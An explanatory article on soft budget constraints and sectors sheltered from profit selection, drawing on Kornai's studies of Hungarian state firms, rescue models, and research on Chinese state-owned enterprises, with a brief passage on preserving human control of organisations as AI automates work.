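# Soft budget constraints and sectors sheltered from selection by profit

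## How an organisation can survive with higher costs

An organisation has a soft budget constraint when its managers expect someone else to cover its deficits and act on that expectation. The Hungarian economist János Kornai first applied the idea to firms in socialist economies, and economists have since applied it to market economies. An organisation with a hard budget constraint must cover its spending from its own revenue and resources, or cut back and close.

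Outside help is one reason some organisations last for decades although rivals do the same work more cheaply. Other reasons have little to do with deficits. A family may keep a mill that earns less than its money would earn elsewhere, a law may reserve certain work for certain firms, and a religious community may refuse machines that its neighbours use. The term sheltered sector covers all these cases and means a group of organisations that survive with higher costs, or without seeking profit, because something weakens the pressure from cheaper rivals. Sheltered sectors differ in who covers the extra cost, for how long, what makes them stop, and what happens to the workers meanwhile.

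### Selection by profit

A firm with higher costs than its rivals usually loses customers if it charges more than they do, and earns less on each sale if it matches their price. With less money coming in, it puts off repairs, loses its better workers and borrows on worse terms, until the owners sell up or run out of money. Meanwhile, the cheaper firms have profits to spend on expansion. Economists can describe this as selection by profit, in which organisations that cannot cover their costs shrink or close while cheaper ones grow.

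Selection by profit does not require anyone to intend it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the American economist Armen Alchian (1950) compared it to natural selection and argued that economists could predict which kinds of firm would survive without assuming that anyone in them knew how to maximise profit. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where cars will still be travelling after the others have run out of petrol. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the remaining traffic would be there instead, even though every traveller had made the same choice.

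In Alchian's account, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible one, and it has to do better only than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race that the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. So an organisation that cares little about profit can last indefinitely as long as it covers its costs, and a whole trade can be wasteful without any firm closing, until a competitor with lower costs appears.

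Factory data suggest that selection by profit is real but incomplete. Economists compare plants by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined (many studies also count materials). *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), a survey of the research, reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the average ratio was above five to one. More productive plants were more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry studied, but enough weak plants stayed open to produce these ratios.

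By Syverson's figures, a plant keeps roughly 60 to 80 per cent of its productivity lead or lag from one year to the next. At that rate, between 8 and 33 per cent of the gap would remain after five years. The general slowness of competition therefore does not fully explain why an organisation stays well behind its rivals for thirty years.

The productivity gap between plants has not narrowed over time. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024), which cover 86 American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 75th percentile of the average industry produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work in 2021 as a plant at the 25th percentile, up from about 2.3 times in 1987. Some of this gap reflects machinery, since workers with better equipment make more in an hour. When all inputs are counted, the ratio was about 1.7 in 2021 and 1.6 in 1987.

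These figures mix efficiency with price. Researchers usually see a plant's revenue but not the quantity of goods it ships, so a plant that charges a lot because it has no competitor nearby looks efficient. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately. They found that technical efficiency and demand each affected survival, and that earlier work had understated both effects. Because demand has its own effect, a firm with high costs can survive if enough people want what it sells.

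The pressure varies with policy and over time. Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues, in *Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, compared sectors with different tariff changes after a trade reform in Colombia. They found that more foreign competition increased the effect of a plant's productivity on whether it closed. In the United States the pressure seems to have eased. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that the growth and survival of American firms had responded less to their productivity since 2000. Among young high-technology firms the response was half to two thirds of its peak in the 1990s. They attributed the weaker response to rising obstacles to adjusting the workforce and estimated that it was a sizeable drag on productivity growth, though the journal version, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), described the evidence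 for an economy-wide drag as suggestive. Ayerst, Nguyen and Restuccia (2025), in *The Micro and Macro Productivity of Nations*, found that poorer countries had more low-productivity firms and greater distortions, which are conditions that keep labour and capital from moving to better firms.

Luck also matters, and it makes long survival hard to interpret. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses that lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. Alchian concluded that nobody can infer skill from a firm's age without knowing how many firms started out. The same caution applies to a cooperative or a family mill that has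 lasted a century, because the ones that failed are easy to overlook.

### When someone else pays the losses

A firm can fail Alchian's test year after year and stay open if someone covers its losses. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, wrote that a firm's budget constraint softens when the link between its earnings and spending loosens because another institution, typically the state, will pay the excess. This supporting organisation can also be a bank or a parent group, and it can help through subsidies, tax exemptions or loans on easy terms.

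In Kornai's definition, a budget constraint is softer the more probable managers think a rescue is. A firm that has never been rescued can therefore have a soft budget if its managers feel sure of help, and a firm that was rescued once, unexpectedly, may still have had a hard one. Kornai, whose best-known evidence came from Hungary's state firms, argued that softness makes managers respond less to prices and reduces efficiency.

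Kornai (1998), in *The Place of the Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in Economic Theory*, called the analysis a theory of exit, meaning how organisations come to an end. He also noted that some price regulation does not soften the budget constraint. An electricity company may have to charge a regulated price and still cover its costs from the revenue. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, compared the theory with work on other commitment problems, in which people find it hard to keep to an earlier decision, such as refusing the next rescue.

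Kornai counted subsidies among the ways to soften a budget constraint, but their effect depends largely on whether they grow with the deficit. Suppose a city gives a theatre a fixed million a year and everyone believes it will never give more. The theatre is sheltered because it can spend more than a commercial rival, but its director still faces a firm limit. If the city pays whatever the theatre overspends, the director has much less reason to watch costs.

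Many sheltered organisations have hard budgets. A family that owns a mill may be content with a low return, but if the mill starts to lose money, nobody else will cover its losses.

### Who covers the missing 10

Suppose that rivals sell a service at 100. That price covers their costs and a normal return, which is roughly what the owners' money would earn in a comparable business. Another organisation needs 110 to provide the same service. The cost gap is the difference between what a sheltered organisation spends on a service and what its cheapest rival would spend on it. Here it is 10, if a normal return counts as a cost, as it does in economics. The missing 10 must come every year from one or more of these groups:

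- Taxpayers or lenders. A government can pay a subsidy or waive a tax. A bank can keep lending to a borrower who will not repay, in which case the loss falls on the bank's owners, or on taxpayers if the state rescues the bank.
- Owners who accept less. If 11 of the 110 is a normal return, owners who are content with 1 can sell at 100.
- Workers who accept less. If wages make up 60 of the 110, a pay cut of one sixth closes the gap. Workers may agree because they own the firm, because they believe in the work, or because there are no other jobs nearby.
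- Customers who cannot or will not go elsewhere, and who pay 110. The law may keep rivals out, the nearest rival may be too far away, or the customers may be loyal.

Several groups can share the extra cost. If it is 10, owners might give up 4 and workers 3 while the city pays the remaining 3. The accounts would then show at most 3 of the 10 as a subsidy.

If nobody gives up the 10, the organisation needs an advantage that its rivals lack. A better site or a rare skill might bring its costs down to 100, or its service might be good enough that people choose to pay 110 for it. Such an organisation can survive without shelter. In practice it is hard to tell whether customers pay extra for quality or because they have no alternative. Cost comparisons can also mislead, since a hospital that treats people who cannot pay will look expensive next to one that turns them away, although they provide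 different services.

The gap has to be covered every year. An organisation that sells 10,000 units a year and has 500,000 in reserve can cover a gap of 10 per unit for five years, after which it needs someone else to cover it. The gap can also grow. If the rivals' price starts at 100 and falls by 3 per cent a year while the sheltered organisation's costs stay at 110, after ten years the rivals sell at about 74 and the gap is 36. People who were willing to give up 10 per unit may well refuse to cover the larger gap.

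### Jobs, skills and control

Money that helps an organisation survive with higher costs may preserve jobs, human-run operations or human control, which are different things. An operation is human-run if people do the work and could keep it going without AI. An organisation is under human control if people can decide what it does and can change or stop it. An organisation can keep people employed and its operations human-run without being under human control.

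A clinic can keep all its doctors, nurses and receptionists and still stop being human-run. Software may rank the patients by urgency and select the tests and treatments, leaving the doctors to sign the forms. If the software then failed, doctors who had not made a diagnosis in years might be unable to keep the clinic open. Staff numbers also don't show whether people control the clinic. That depends on whether a doctor may overrule the software and would know when to, and whether the clinic's board could change or remove it.

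A clinic with four employees and a great deal of automation can be under human control if its board understands the system, rewrites its rules when they work badly and has a workable plan for switching it off. There can be very little human control in a clinic where staff do everything by hand, if they follow quotas from a head-office planning program that nobody has the authority to alter.

A subsidy that depends on headcount pays for jobs, but it gives no one a reason to maintain the skills staff need to work unaided, and it gives staff no authority over the software.

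The distinction matters for whether people stay in charge of organisations as AI improves. Suppose that automated firms learn to provide a service at a cost of 80, while firms that keep people in charge still need 100. Selection by profit would then work against the firms with people in charge, even if no one wanted that result. Some researchers fear that people will lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles in the economy, the state and culture, which they call gradual disempowerment. It is not certain that human control will put firms at a disadvantage, since customers may pay extra for it or automated rivals may make expensive mistakes. If it does, organisations under less pressure to make a profit become important, but it is an open question how much human control they could preserve. Schools, hospitals, cooperatives and state firms might keep people in charge, or they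 might keep the staff and hand over the decisions to AI. It is also unclear who would go on paying the difference as the automated price fell.

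## Hungary's state firms, 1975 to 1980: the soft budget constraint measured

In 1968, Hungary's communist government stopped setting compulsory production targets for most state firms and told managers to make profits instead. Workers received part of their pay as a share of their firm's profit, to give them the same incentive. But the government rarely let a firm fail, and a manager whose firm lost money could usually count on a subsidy, a tax concession or a new loan.

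Kornai developed the idea of the soft budget constraint while watching this reform. He had been a committed communist in his youth, and Skidelsky (2007), in *Winning a Gamble with Communism*, credits him with later applying Marx's method to socialism itself. Kornai first expressed the idea in 1976 and made it the basis of his best-known book, *Economics of Shortage*, in 1980. The word "party" does not appear in that book. Kornai (2012), in *What Economics of Shortage and The Socialist System Have to Say*, explained that he had censored himself so that it could be published legally in Hungary. He did not trace the behaviour of ministries and firms to the Communist Party's power and ideology until 1992, in *The Socialist System*.

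### How the state rescued firms, and why

In *Softness of the Budget Constraint* (1984), Kornai and his colleague Ágnes Matits listed four ways to soften a firm's budget constraint: subsidies that make up for losses or rising costs, tax exemptions granted for the same reason, credit from banks that favour firms in trouble or don't insist on repayment, and official prices that follow a firm's costs. When the price office lets a firm charge more because its costs have risen, the firm's customers pay for the rescue, and no subsidy appears in any budget.

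None of these arrangements makes a budget soft by itself. A firm that borrows can still have a hard budget if lenders eventually cut it off, and so can a heavily taxed firm that cannot bargain over its taxes. Kornai and Matits also counted it as softening when the state took away most of an unusually good profit, because success then matters less to a manager, just as failure matters less when the state rescues firms.

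The motives for rescue are harder to observe. Kornai stressed paternalism, meaning that ministries treated firms as dependants and felt responsible for them. A government may also fear that closing a firm will bring down its suppliers, or that laid-off workers will protest. Officials who approved a project may prefer to keep paying for it rather than admit a mistake.

*The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* offers one rival explanation, based on planning rather than sympathy. It traces softness to the method of material balances, in which planners matched the supply of each major good with its uses. If a planner has already promised a factory's steel to other factories, closing the factory because it loses money leaves them without steel. This explains well why planners in a fully planned economy would keep loss-makers open, but it explains less about Hungary after 1968, where rescues continued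 although compulsory targets had mostly gone.

### What the balance sheets showed

Kornai and Matits tested the theory on the accounts of all Hungary's state-owned firms from 1975 to 1980. For 1980 alone they had 113 balance-sheet items from each of 1,636 firms. The Ministry of Industry commissioned this research on the flow of money between the state and the firms. A Ministry of Finance study had counted 228 separate taxes, subsidies and other measures that affected profits, so Kornai and Matits looked at their combined effect.

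They began with what they called original profit. This was the profit a firm would have made in a given year, at the prices then in force, if the state had taken no taxes from it and given it no help. They then added the subsidies and subtracted the taxes in stages, and at each stage divided profit by the value of the firm's assets to get its profitability. The results for 1980 were:

| All state-owned firms, 1980 | Before redistribution | On the official balance sheet | After all redistribution |
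|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms making a loss | 24.02% | 2.32% | 0.18% |
| Firms with profitability above 30% | 168 | 68 | 8 |
| Variance of profitability, as Kornai and Matits report it | 29.35 | 9.59 | 5.06 |

The number of loss-making firms fell from about 393 to about three. Subsidies came to 1.09 times the firms' total original profit, and taxes to 1.28 times. State firms as a group therefore paid in more than they got back, and the profitable ones covered the losses of the others. Trading companies lost the most, an average of about 12 per cent of the value of their assets in 1980, while health and cultural services gained 8.5 per cent.

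Across the whole economy in 1980, the correlation between firms' profitability before and after state redistribution was 0.22, about the same as in 1978 and 1979. If the state had taxed every firm at the same rate, it would have been close to 1. In industry it was 0.12 in 1978, 0.07 in 1979 and practically zero in 1980. A few extreme cases can make a correlation low, and Kornai and Matits found that redistribution was strongest among firms with losses or very high profits. Firms in the middle kept a closer link between what they earned and what they were left with.

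State farms were different, with a correlation of 0.86 in 1979 and 0.73 in 1980. Kornai and Matits suggested that this was because cooperatives, household plots and private farms dominated Hungarian agriculture and worked for profit, and state farms and the officials who supervised them partly adapted to these neighbours. So state ownership alone did not determine how soft a budget was.

Workers' profit shares were supposed to rise and fall with profits, but even firms that made losses paid them. In most sectors and years, Kornai and Matits found no significant correlation between the shares and any measure of profit, but a rather close one between the shares and wages. In the food industry, workers at more profitable firms received smaller shares. In light industry, the shares did rise with profit, as the reformers had intended.

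Closures are the most direct test of selection by profit, and very few firms closed. For every 100 firms that operated throughout the five years, the state closed or merged 6.5. Yet more than 20 per cent of firms had a negative original profit year after year. The firms that disappeared were mostly the more profitable ones. In light industry, for example, the firms about to close or merge in 1978 had an average original profitability of 21.47 per cent, compared with 8.76 per cent for the survivors. In Syverson's survey, by contrast, more productive plants were more likely to survive almost everywhere.

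The finding about closures comes from a comparison that covers only industry in 1978 and 1979. In two cases, mining in 1978 and food in 1979, the firms that disappeared were less profitable than the survivors. Few firms closed, so each average must be based on a small number of them. Some of the firms that disappeared had merged with others, and merging a profitable firm with a weak one is itself a way of covering losses. The evidence is strong that losses did not lead to closure, but much weaker that the state preferred to close good firms.

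Kornai and Matits also concluded that investment did not depend on past profits. Their figures support this for original profit, before redistribution, which had correlations of -0.11 to -0.01 with later investment. For the profit a firm kept after redistribution, some correlations reached 0.26 to 0.30. Across some 1,600 firms, correlations that large are unlikely to come from chance, although a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation. The profit a firm kept seems to have mattered a little, but the state had largely decided how much that would be.

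The study has two larger limits. It measured subsidies and taxes but not bank credit or price-setting, which Kornai and Matits suspected were also soft. Original profit also depends on official prices, so a well-run firm could show a loss because the price office kept its price low. Kornai and Matits said they did not treat original profit as a measure of efficiency. The 24 per cent of firms that made a loss before redistribution were therefore not necessarily those with the highest costs, and the figures cannot show the cost gap between Hungarian firms and lower-cost rivals.

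The figures show that firms had little reason to fear losses. This surprised Kornai and Matits, who had expected the 1968 reform to have hardened budgets at least somewhat. They found no sign that it had, though they had no comparable figures from before 1968.

### Why a government cannot keep its promise

Hungarian officials repeatedly announced in the late 1970s that they would be stricter with state firms. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin built a model that explains why such announcements often fail, and Kornai, Maskin and Roland built their survey around it. In the model, a supporting organisation rescues projects that it regrets starting.

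Suppose that managers propose projects to a ministry. Each manager knows whether a project is good or poor, but the ministry can't tell. It pays 1 to start each project. A good project finishes on that money. A poor one runs out of money halfway, and the ministry must then choose between paying another 1 to finish it and closing it. The ministry cares about the money, the manager and everyone else the project affects, such as workers and suppliers. With illustrative numbers, its choice looks like this:

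| A poor project, once the first 1 is spent | Rescue | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Further spending | -1 | 0 |
| Money the project returns | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Benefit to the manager | 0.3 | -0.2 |
| Benefit to others | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total from this point on | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total including the first 1 | -0.4 | -0.8 |

The ministry has already spent the first 1 and can't get it back, so it compares the 0.6 from a rescue with the 0.2 from no rescue, and rescues the project. Each step makes sense, but the project loses 0.4 overall, so it would have been better not to start it.

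Managers can work out in advance whether to submit a poor project. A manager gets 0.3 if the ministry rescues the project and -0.2 if the ministry closes it. If the chance of rescue is p, the manager expects 0.3p - 0.2(1 - p), which is zero when p is 0.4. Managers therefore submit poor projects only when p is above 0.4.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the possible projects are good and each good one is worth 0.5 after costs. If managers believe the ministry will close poor projects, they propose only good ones, and the average value across all possible projects is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. If managers are sure of rescue, they also propose the poor 40 per cent, which lose 0.4 each, and the average falls to 0.14.

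A ministry that promises not to rescue poor projects but keeps that promise only half the time can do worse than one that makes no promise. If it rescues half the poor projects and closes the rest, managers still submit all of them, because the 0.5 chance of rescue is above the 0.4 threshold at which submitting is worthwhile. The ministry then loses 0.4 on each project it rescues and 0.8 on each one it closes, and the average value drops to 0.06. A ministry that rescues only one poor project in ten does no lasting harm, because managers with poor projects don't submit them. This fits Kornai's point that expectations matter more than any single rescue.

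The argument holds even without the ministry's concern for people. Suppose a bank cares only about money and a rescued project returns 1.5 instead of 0.9. The bank gains 0.5 if it spends another 1 on the rescue and 0.4 if it closes the project, so it chooses the rescue, although it has then spent 2 to get back 1.5. Dewatripont and Maskin argued that many small lenders can be less willing to rescue a project than one big lender, because the first lender must share the returns with whoever provides the second loan and so has less reason to make the rescue work. But small lenders may also turn away good projects that take a long time to pay off.

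The model fits new investments better than old loss-makers. Hungarian ministries could see from the accounts which firms lost money every year, so hidden information can't explain their continued support. The comparison between rescue and closure still applies to these firms, because closing one cost more in a given year than keeping it open, but the other motives apply too.

### Weak cost control, shortage and slow innovation

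Kornai later compared the soft budget constraint to an insurance policy that pays for all damage, so the holder has no reason to take care. A manager in Hungary who cut costs could expect the state to tax away part of the saving.

Firms that don't have to worry about losses also ask for more of everything. *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the economist Gérard Roland, who explained in an appreciation of Kornai that such firms hardly responded to prices and that their growing demands led to general shortages. Shortages then gave managers another reason to ask for too much. A factory that might not get steel next month orders extra today, which leaves less for others. Managers hoarded labour in the same way. Hungary had too few workers in many places, and in many others it had what Kornai called "unemployment within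 the gates", where people had jobs but too little to do.

Soft budgets do not produce shortages everywhere. Kornai wrote that they may generate excess demand only under certain conditions. If prices are free to rise, a firm that orders too much steel drives up the price of steel, and the waste appears as higher spending and larger subsidies. Hungarian households waited years for state housing, telephone lines and cars partly because the state held prices down and limited supply, so the queues do not reliably measure how soft firms' budgets were.

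Soft budgets can also slow innovation. New products often fail, and a sensible way to find the good ones is to start many and stop most of them early. A ministry that can't bring itself to stop projects has to be careful about starting them, so it asks for more studies and approvals. These screen out some poor projects, but also unusual ones whose value nobody can demonstrate in advance. Failing firms also hold on to engineers, buildings and machines that new firms could use.

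### Politicians who buy jobs

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave a different account of why states subsidise inefficient firms. In their theory, a politician wants a firm to employ more people than it needs, because workers vote and unions organise. The manager would rather not, so the politician offers a subsidy from the treasury in return. Suppose a factory needs 800 workers but employs 1,000, and each costs 10 a year. The extra 200 workers cost 2,000 a year. The manager agrees if the subsidy is at least that much, and the politician agrees if the votes are worth the trouble of providing it.

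In this account, the politician pays the subsidy to buy jobs, and would pay it even if the firm had never been in trouble, so nobody is breaking an earlier promise. The remedy is therefore different. Better screening of projects would not help, but it might help to make it harder for politicians to spend the treasury's money, or to have private owners who demand a higher price for each extra job.

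The theory of bought votes fits the surplus labour in Chinese state firms better than it fits Hungary in the 1970s. When there are more vacancies than jobseekers, as there were in Hungary until May 1990, a laid-off worker can find another job, and a politician gains little by paying to keep the old one. The theory would also predict more help for large or well-connected firms. Kornai and Matits could not confirm this, but their results were inconclusive, and Hungary had no competitive elections at the time. The theory is more plausible for the 1990s, when governments had to win elections and unemployment was high.

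### What happened when the money stopped

After the change of system, Hungary tightened budgets further than any of its neighbours. Kornai reported in *The Evolution of Financial Discipline under the Post-Socialist System* that subsidies fell from 12 per cent of national output to under 3 per cent. Between 1976 and 1982, about 26 firms a year had closed, many for reasons other than money. In 1992 creditors and others filed 10,184 requests to liquidate firms, and the courts announced 2,227 liquidations. The figures are not directly comparable, because filings are not closures and Hungary had many new private companies by 1992, but the increase is far too large to come from differences in counting alone.

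Some firms adapted quickly. After the communist trading bloc collapsed, the share of Hungary's exports going to the European Community doubled very quickly. Liquidators often split huge enterprises into smaller units and sold their assets. Kornai counted both changes as benefits of financial discipline, but losing their eastern markets would have pushed firms towards the West anyway, and his figures don't separate the two causes.

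Other firms made up for lost state money by not paying each other. A factory that lost its subsidy stopped paying its suppliers, who then couldn't pay theirs. In 1979, 52 firms were involuntary creditors, and their customers owed them 7.9 billion forints. By April 1992 there were 1,143, owed 197 billion. Inflation accounts for part of the rise, but by late 1991 these unpaid bills equalled 132 per cent of all bank lending to firms. The total fell to 104 billion by the end of 1992, and Kornai cautiously attributed part of the fall to the wave of bankruptcies. Courts took three to four months to issue a payment order, and the press reported that some creditors sent strong young men to threaten debtors at home.

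The government also kept making exceptions. Politicians gave in to regional and industrial lobbies, and some bailouts resulted from private bargaining. Kornai wanted the law to set the conditions for any rescue, with a fixed end date and public scrutiny, so that firms would believe the government when it refused to rescue them. In the model's terms, he was trying to keep the chance of rescue below the point at which managers count on it. In the second half of 1992, by contrast, Russia's central bank lent enormous sums to state firms near bankruptcy so that they could keep their workers and pay wages.

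Much of the burden of the change fell on Hungarian workers. Unemployment rose above 12 per cent in a country where people had taken a job for granted for decades. State firms had also provided flats, canteen meals, holidays, medical treatment and kindergartens, which they dropped as they began to work for profit. Kornai described this as a choice between efficiency and security. He held that tighter budgets contributed to the fall in output but were not its only cause, since every post-socialist economy went into recession.

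Two decades later, many Hungarians missed the old system. In a 2010 survey of 1,000 people that Kornai reported, 78 per cent agreed wholly or partly that the old system had paid more attention to the problems of ordinary people. Kornai thought this was partly because people remembered the comfortable final years more than the executions and prison sentences at the start. The survey questions covered the system as a whole, so the results can't show how much of the regret was about losing secure jobs.

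## China's state-owned enterprises since 1998: the efficiency gap, and AI without layoffs

Hungary cut most of its subsidies to state firms within a few years of the end of communist rule. China moved more slowly and kept more of its state sector. From the late 1990s, the Chinese government closed or sold most of its small state-owned enterprises (firms that sell their output and that a government owns or controls) but kept the largest. These have operated alongside private firms since, so economists can measure how much less efficient they are and who pays for the difference.

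### How economists measure the gap

The simplest measure of the efficiency gap is return on assets, a firm's annual profit divided by the value of what it owns. Harrison, Meyer and colleagues calculated returns from a government survey of medium and large manufacturers between 1998 and 2013 in *Can a Tiger Change Its Stripes?* (2019). They counted a firm as state-owned if the state was its controlling shareholder or held more than half its capital. State firms on average lost money at first. Their returns later rose above zero, but private firms' returns were already nearly 10 percentage points higher, and the gap widened from 2004.

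Profit depends on interest and subsidies as well as on how well a firm works, so economists also compare total factor productivity. Jurzyk and Ruane (2021), in *Resource Misallocation Among Listed Firms in China*, did this for some 3,700 companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2002 to 2019. For each firm they calculated

productivity = value added ÷ (capital^a × labour^(1 − a))

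Value added is revenue minus the cost of materials and other bought-in inputs, and a is the weight of capital in the firm's industry. State firms were 30 per cent less productive than private firms in the same sector. Most of the gap came from capital, as state firms produced over 50 per cent less per unit of capital but only 6 per cent less per worker. If capital and labour each have a weight of one half, halving output per unit of capital multiplies productivity by 0.71, and the 6 per cent loss on labour multiplies it by 0.97. Together they multiply productivity by 0.69, a fall of 31 per cent.

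Averages like these can't isolate the effect of ownership, because state firms also differ from private ones in size, location and history. To estimate that effect, economists match each firm that the state sold with a similar firm that it kept, and compare how the two changed. If the sold firm's productivity rises from 100 to 125 while the other's rises from 100 to 110, they attribute only the gain from 110 to 125, or about 14 per cent, to the sale.

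### Why the gap is hard to read

Jurzyk and Ruane's measure of productivity reflects prices as well as efficiency, as the figures for American plants do, so a monopoly's high prices or a utility's low prices distort it. A 30 per cent gap in productivity therefore does not mean that state firms waste 30 per cent of what they use.

Cheap credit covers state firms' extra costs, but it also widens the efficiency gap. A private firm that borrows at 6 per cent will buy a machine only if it expects to earn at least 6 per cent on it, while a state firm that borrows at 4 per cent will also buy machines that earn 4 or 5 per cent. The state firm's output per unit of capital is then lower even if it runs every machine perfectly. Jurzyk and Ruane found that listed state firms paid roughly a quarter less interest relative to their debts than private ones, and estimated that this could explain half the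 gap in capital productivity.

Social duties have a similar effect. If labour has a weight of one half, a factory that employs 1,000 workers to please a politician looks about 11 per cent less productive than a rival that does the same work with 800. The extra 200 workers count as an input, but the city's benefit from keeping them employed does not count as output. Jurzyk and Ruane cite research on Chinese business groups that found chairmen of state firms moved capital to prop up units in areas with high unemployment. Whether that is waste depends on what would have happened to the workers otherwise, which the accounts don't show.

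A further difficulty is that officials did not choose at random which firms to sell or close. If a government closes its ten worst firms, the average productivity of its firms rises even if none of them has improved. If it sells firms that are already recovering, the sale looks more effective than it was. Harrison and colleagues found signs of this in China, where firms had begun to improve in the year before privatisation. Careful matching reduces the problem, but only for differences that the data record, such as size, sector and province.

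### Surplus workers before the reform

Before the sales and closures, state firms kept far more people than they needed, especially in offices. Li and Liang (1998), in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*, found that employing workers outside production, making investments that earned below-average returns, and paying excessive bonuses had added significantly to the losses of unprofitable Chinese firms. They found no evidence that firms cut back on any of these in response to losses.

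Li and Liang took this as support for three explanations of soft budgets. Surplus staff fitted the theory that politicians buy jobs, and poor investments fitted the theory that lenders cannot tell good projects from bad ones and cannot refuse to rescue the bad ones. Bonuses pointed to insider control, in which managers and workers pay themselves money that belongs to the state. The three explanations are compatible, but the findings don't show whether firms would have controlled their costs if the government had removed only one cause.

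State firms did eventually dismiss workers on a large scale in the late 1990s. *Political economy of labor retrenchment* (2006) found that the worse a firm was doing, the more of its workforce it cut. In traditional state firms, but not in those the state had already turned into companies with shares, the decision also depended on the local government's finances and on whether laid-off workers could find new jobs nearby. Workers in the traditional firms thus had some protection, which varied with these local conditions.

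### Keeping the large firms and releasing the small

The government's slogan for the reform was "grasp the large and let go of the small". Officials sold or closed small state firms, merged large ones into state-controlled industrial groups, and founded new ones. By Jurzyk and Ruane's figures, state firms' share of industrial output fell from 50 to 30 per cent between 1998 and 2005. In Harrison and colleagues' data, the number of state firms in 2013 was 22 per cent of the 1998 number. Privatised firms still operating made up another 13 per cent of the 1998 number, and most of the others had gone.

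Selection by profit worked better in China in this period than in Hungary in the 1970s. The firms that closed between 1998 and 2007 were smaller and produced little per worker and per unit of capital. The remaining state firms caught up with private firms in output per worker, and their total factor productivity grew faster. Economists who followed individual firms through these years attributed about 20 per cent of the growth in China's total factor productivity to state-sector reform.

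State firms' output per unit of capital did not catch up with that of private firms, most likely because the reform made state firms bear the cost of surplus workers but left them with cheap loans. Bank credit, which Kornai and Matits could not measure in Hungary, became the main way of supporting state firms in China.

Supervision also helped. In 2003 the government set up the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) to act as the owner of state firms. Li and Zhang (2022), cited by Harrison and colleagues, estimated that state firms were 20 per cent less productive than private ones and that SASAC's creation halved the gap, partly because state firms began to pay less for their inputs. Their data end in 2007. The listed state firms in Jurzyk and Ruane's sample fell further behind private firms between 2002 and 2009, so the gain may not have extended to the biggest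 companies. The gap for listed firms then held steady until 2016 and narrowed slightly by 2019.

### What changed when the state sold a firm

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Privatization on Firm Productivity in China*, compared privatised firms with similar ones the state kept. They found that privatisation raised total factor productivity by 13 to 15 per cent, which is high compared with estimates for other countries that had moved away from central planning. The gain seemed to come from better management. It was larger in competitive industries and smaller for large firms under the central government. Those large firms are the ones the state still holds, so the results from past sales probably overstate what selling the rest would achieve.

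Harrison and colleagues instead asked whether former state firms came to resemble firms that had always been private. The table shows how privatisation changed the former state firms' finances and how far they still differed from always-private firms.

| Measure | Change after privatisation | Remaining difference from always-private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Effective interest rate | up 0.39 points | 1.87 points lower |
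| Loans as a share of output | down 13.25 points | 33.6 points higher |
| Subsidies as a share of output | slightly down, but imprecise | 0.22 points higher |
| Return on assets | up 1.89 points | 7.29 points lower |

Former state firms earned more and received less help after they were sold, but a large gap with private firms remained on every measure. Harrison and colleagues rejected unexpired loan contracts as the explanation for the former state firms' low interest rates, because rates changed as soon as a firm was privatised.

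Lower interest rates were worth much more to these firms than extra subsidies. A former state firm with an output of 100 million yuan and short-term debts of 80 million saves about 1.5 million a year by paying 1.87 percentage points less interest. Its extra subsidy is about 0.2 million. Most of the help therefore comes from lenders and never appears in a government budget.

The interest figures need caution because Harrison and colleagues divided a firm's interest payments by its current liabilities, which normally include unpaid bills as well as loans. Suppliers rarely charge interest, so a firm that paid its suppliers late would seem to borrow cheaply. Some of the 1.87 points may reflect slow payment rather than favorable bank lending. The figures for loans have the same weakness.

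Privatisation looks better when judged by productivity growth. After a sale, a firm's total factor productivity grew 2.4 percentage points a year faster than that of firms the state kept, in a period when average growth was 5.5 per cent. Productivity also grew faster in former state firms than in firms that had always been private, as one would expect if the former state firms were catching up.

State-owned firms may not need a new owner to become more productive. *Industrial reform policies* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) distinguished changes of owner from changes that make a firm's assets and finances resemble a private firm's. The two usually happen together, but the changes in assets and finances were associated with larger productivity gains. The paper recommended that reformers focus less on ownership and more on consolidating assets and improving cash flow. This fits the effect of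 SASAC, which changed how the state supervised its firms without changing their ownership.

*Employment burden, government ownership and soft budget constraints* (Li 2008) tests the theory that budgets are soft because governments make firms carry social duties, above all keeping people employed, and then have to compensate them. If so, a firm that still has these duties after it is sold will keep getting help, and its budget will stay soft. Harrison and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but their study did not measure whether former state firms still had such duties.

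### State firms that did better than private ones

China ranks its state firms in a political hierarchy. *The Consequences of Political Hierarchy* (2026) sorted all state-owned firms between 1998 and 2013 into nine levels of this hierarchy and found that low-ranked firms were 14 per cent more productive than private ones. The result held when the researchers matched firms on their characteristics and when they followed the same firms over time, so a simple difference in the mix of firms can't explain it.

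The researchers tested whether local officials managed these firms better because they knew them well, or protected them. The evidence favoured protection, which makes the 14 per cent hard to interpret. If an official shields a firm from arbitrary fees and inspections, its costs fall and it works better. If the official steers city contracts to the firm or keeps outside competitors from the local market, it can charge customers more, and the higher prices look like higher productivity. The researchers also suggested that local governments might resist the central policy of giving up low-ranked firms, because those firms helped local growth.

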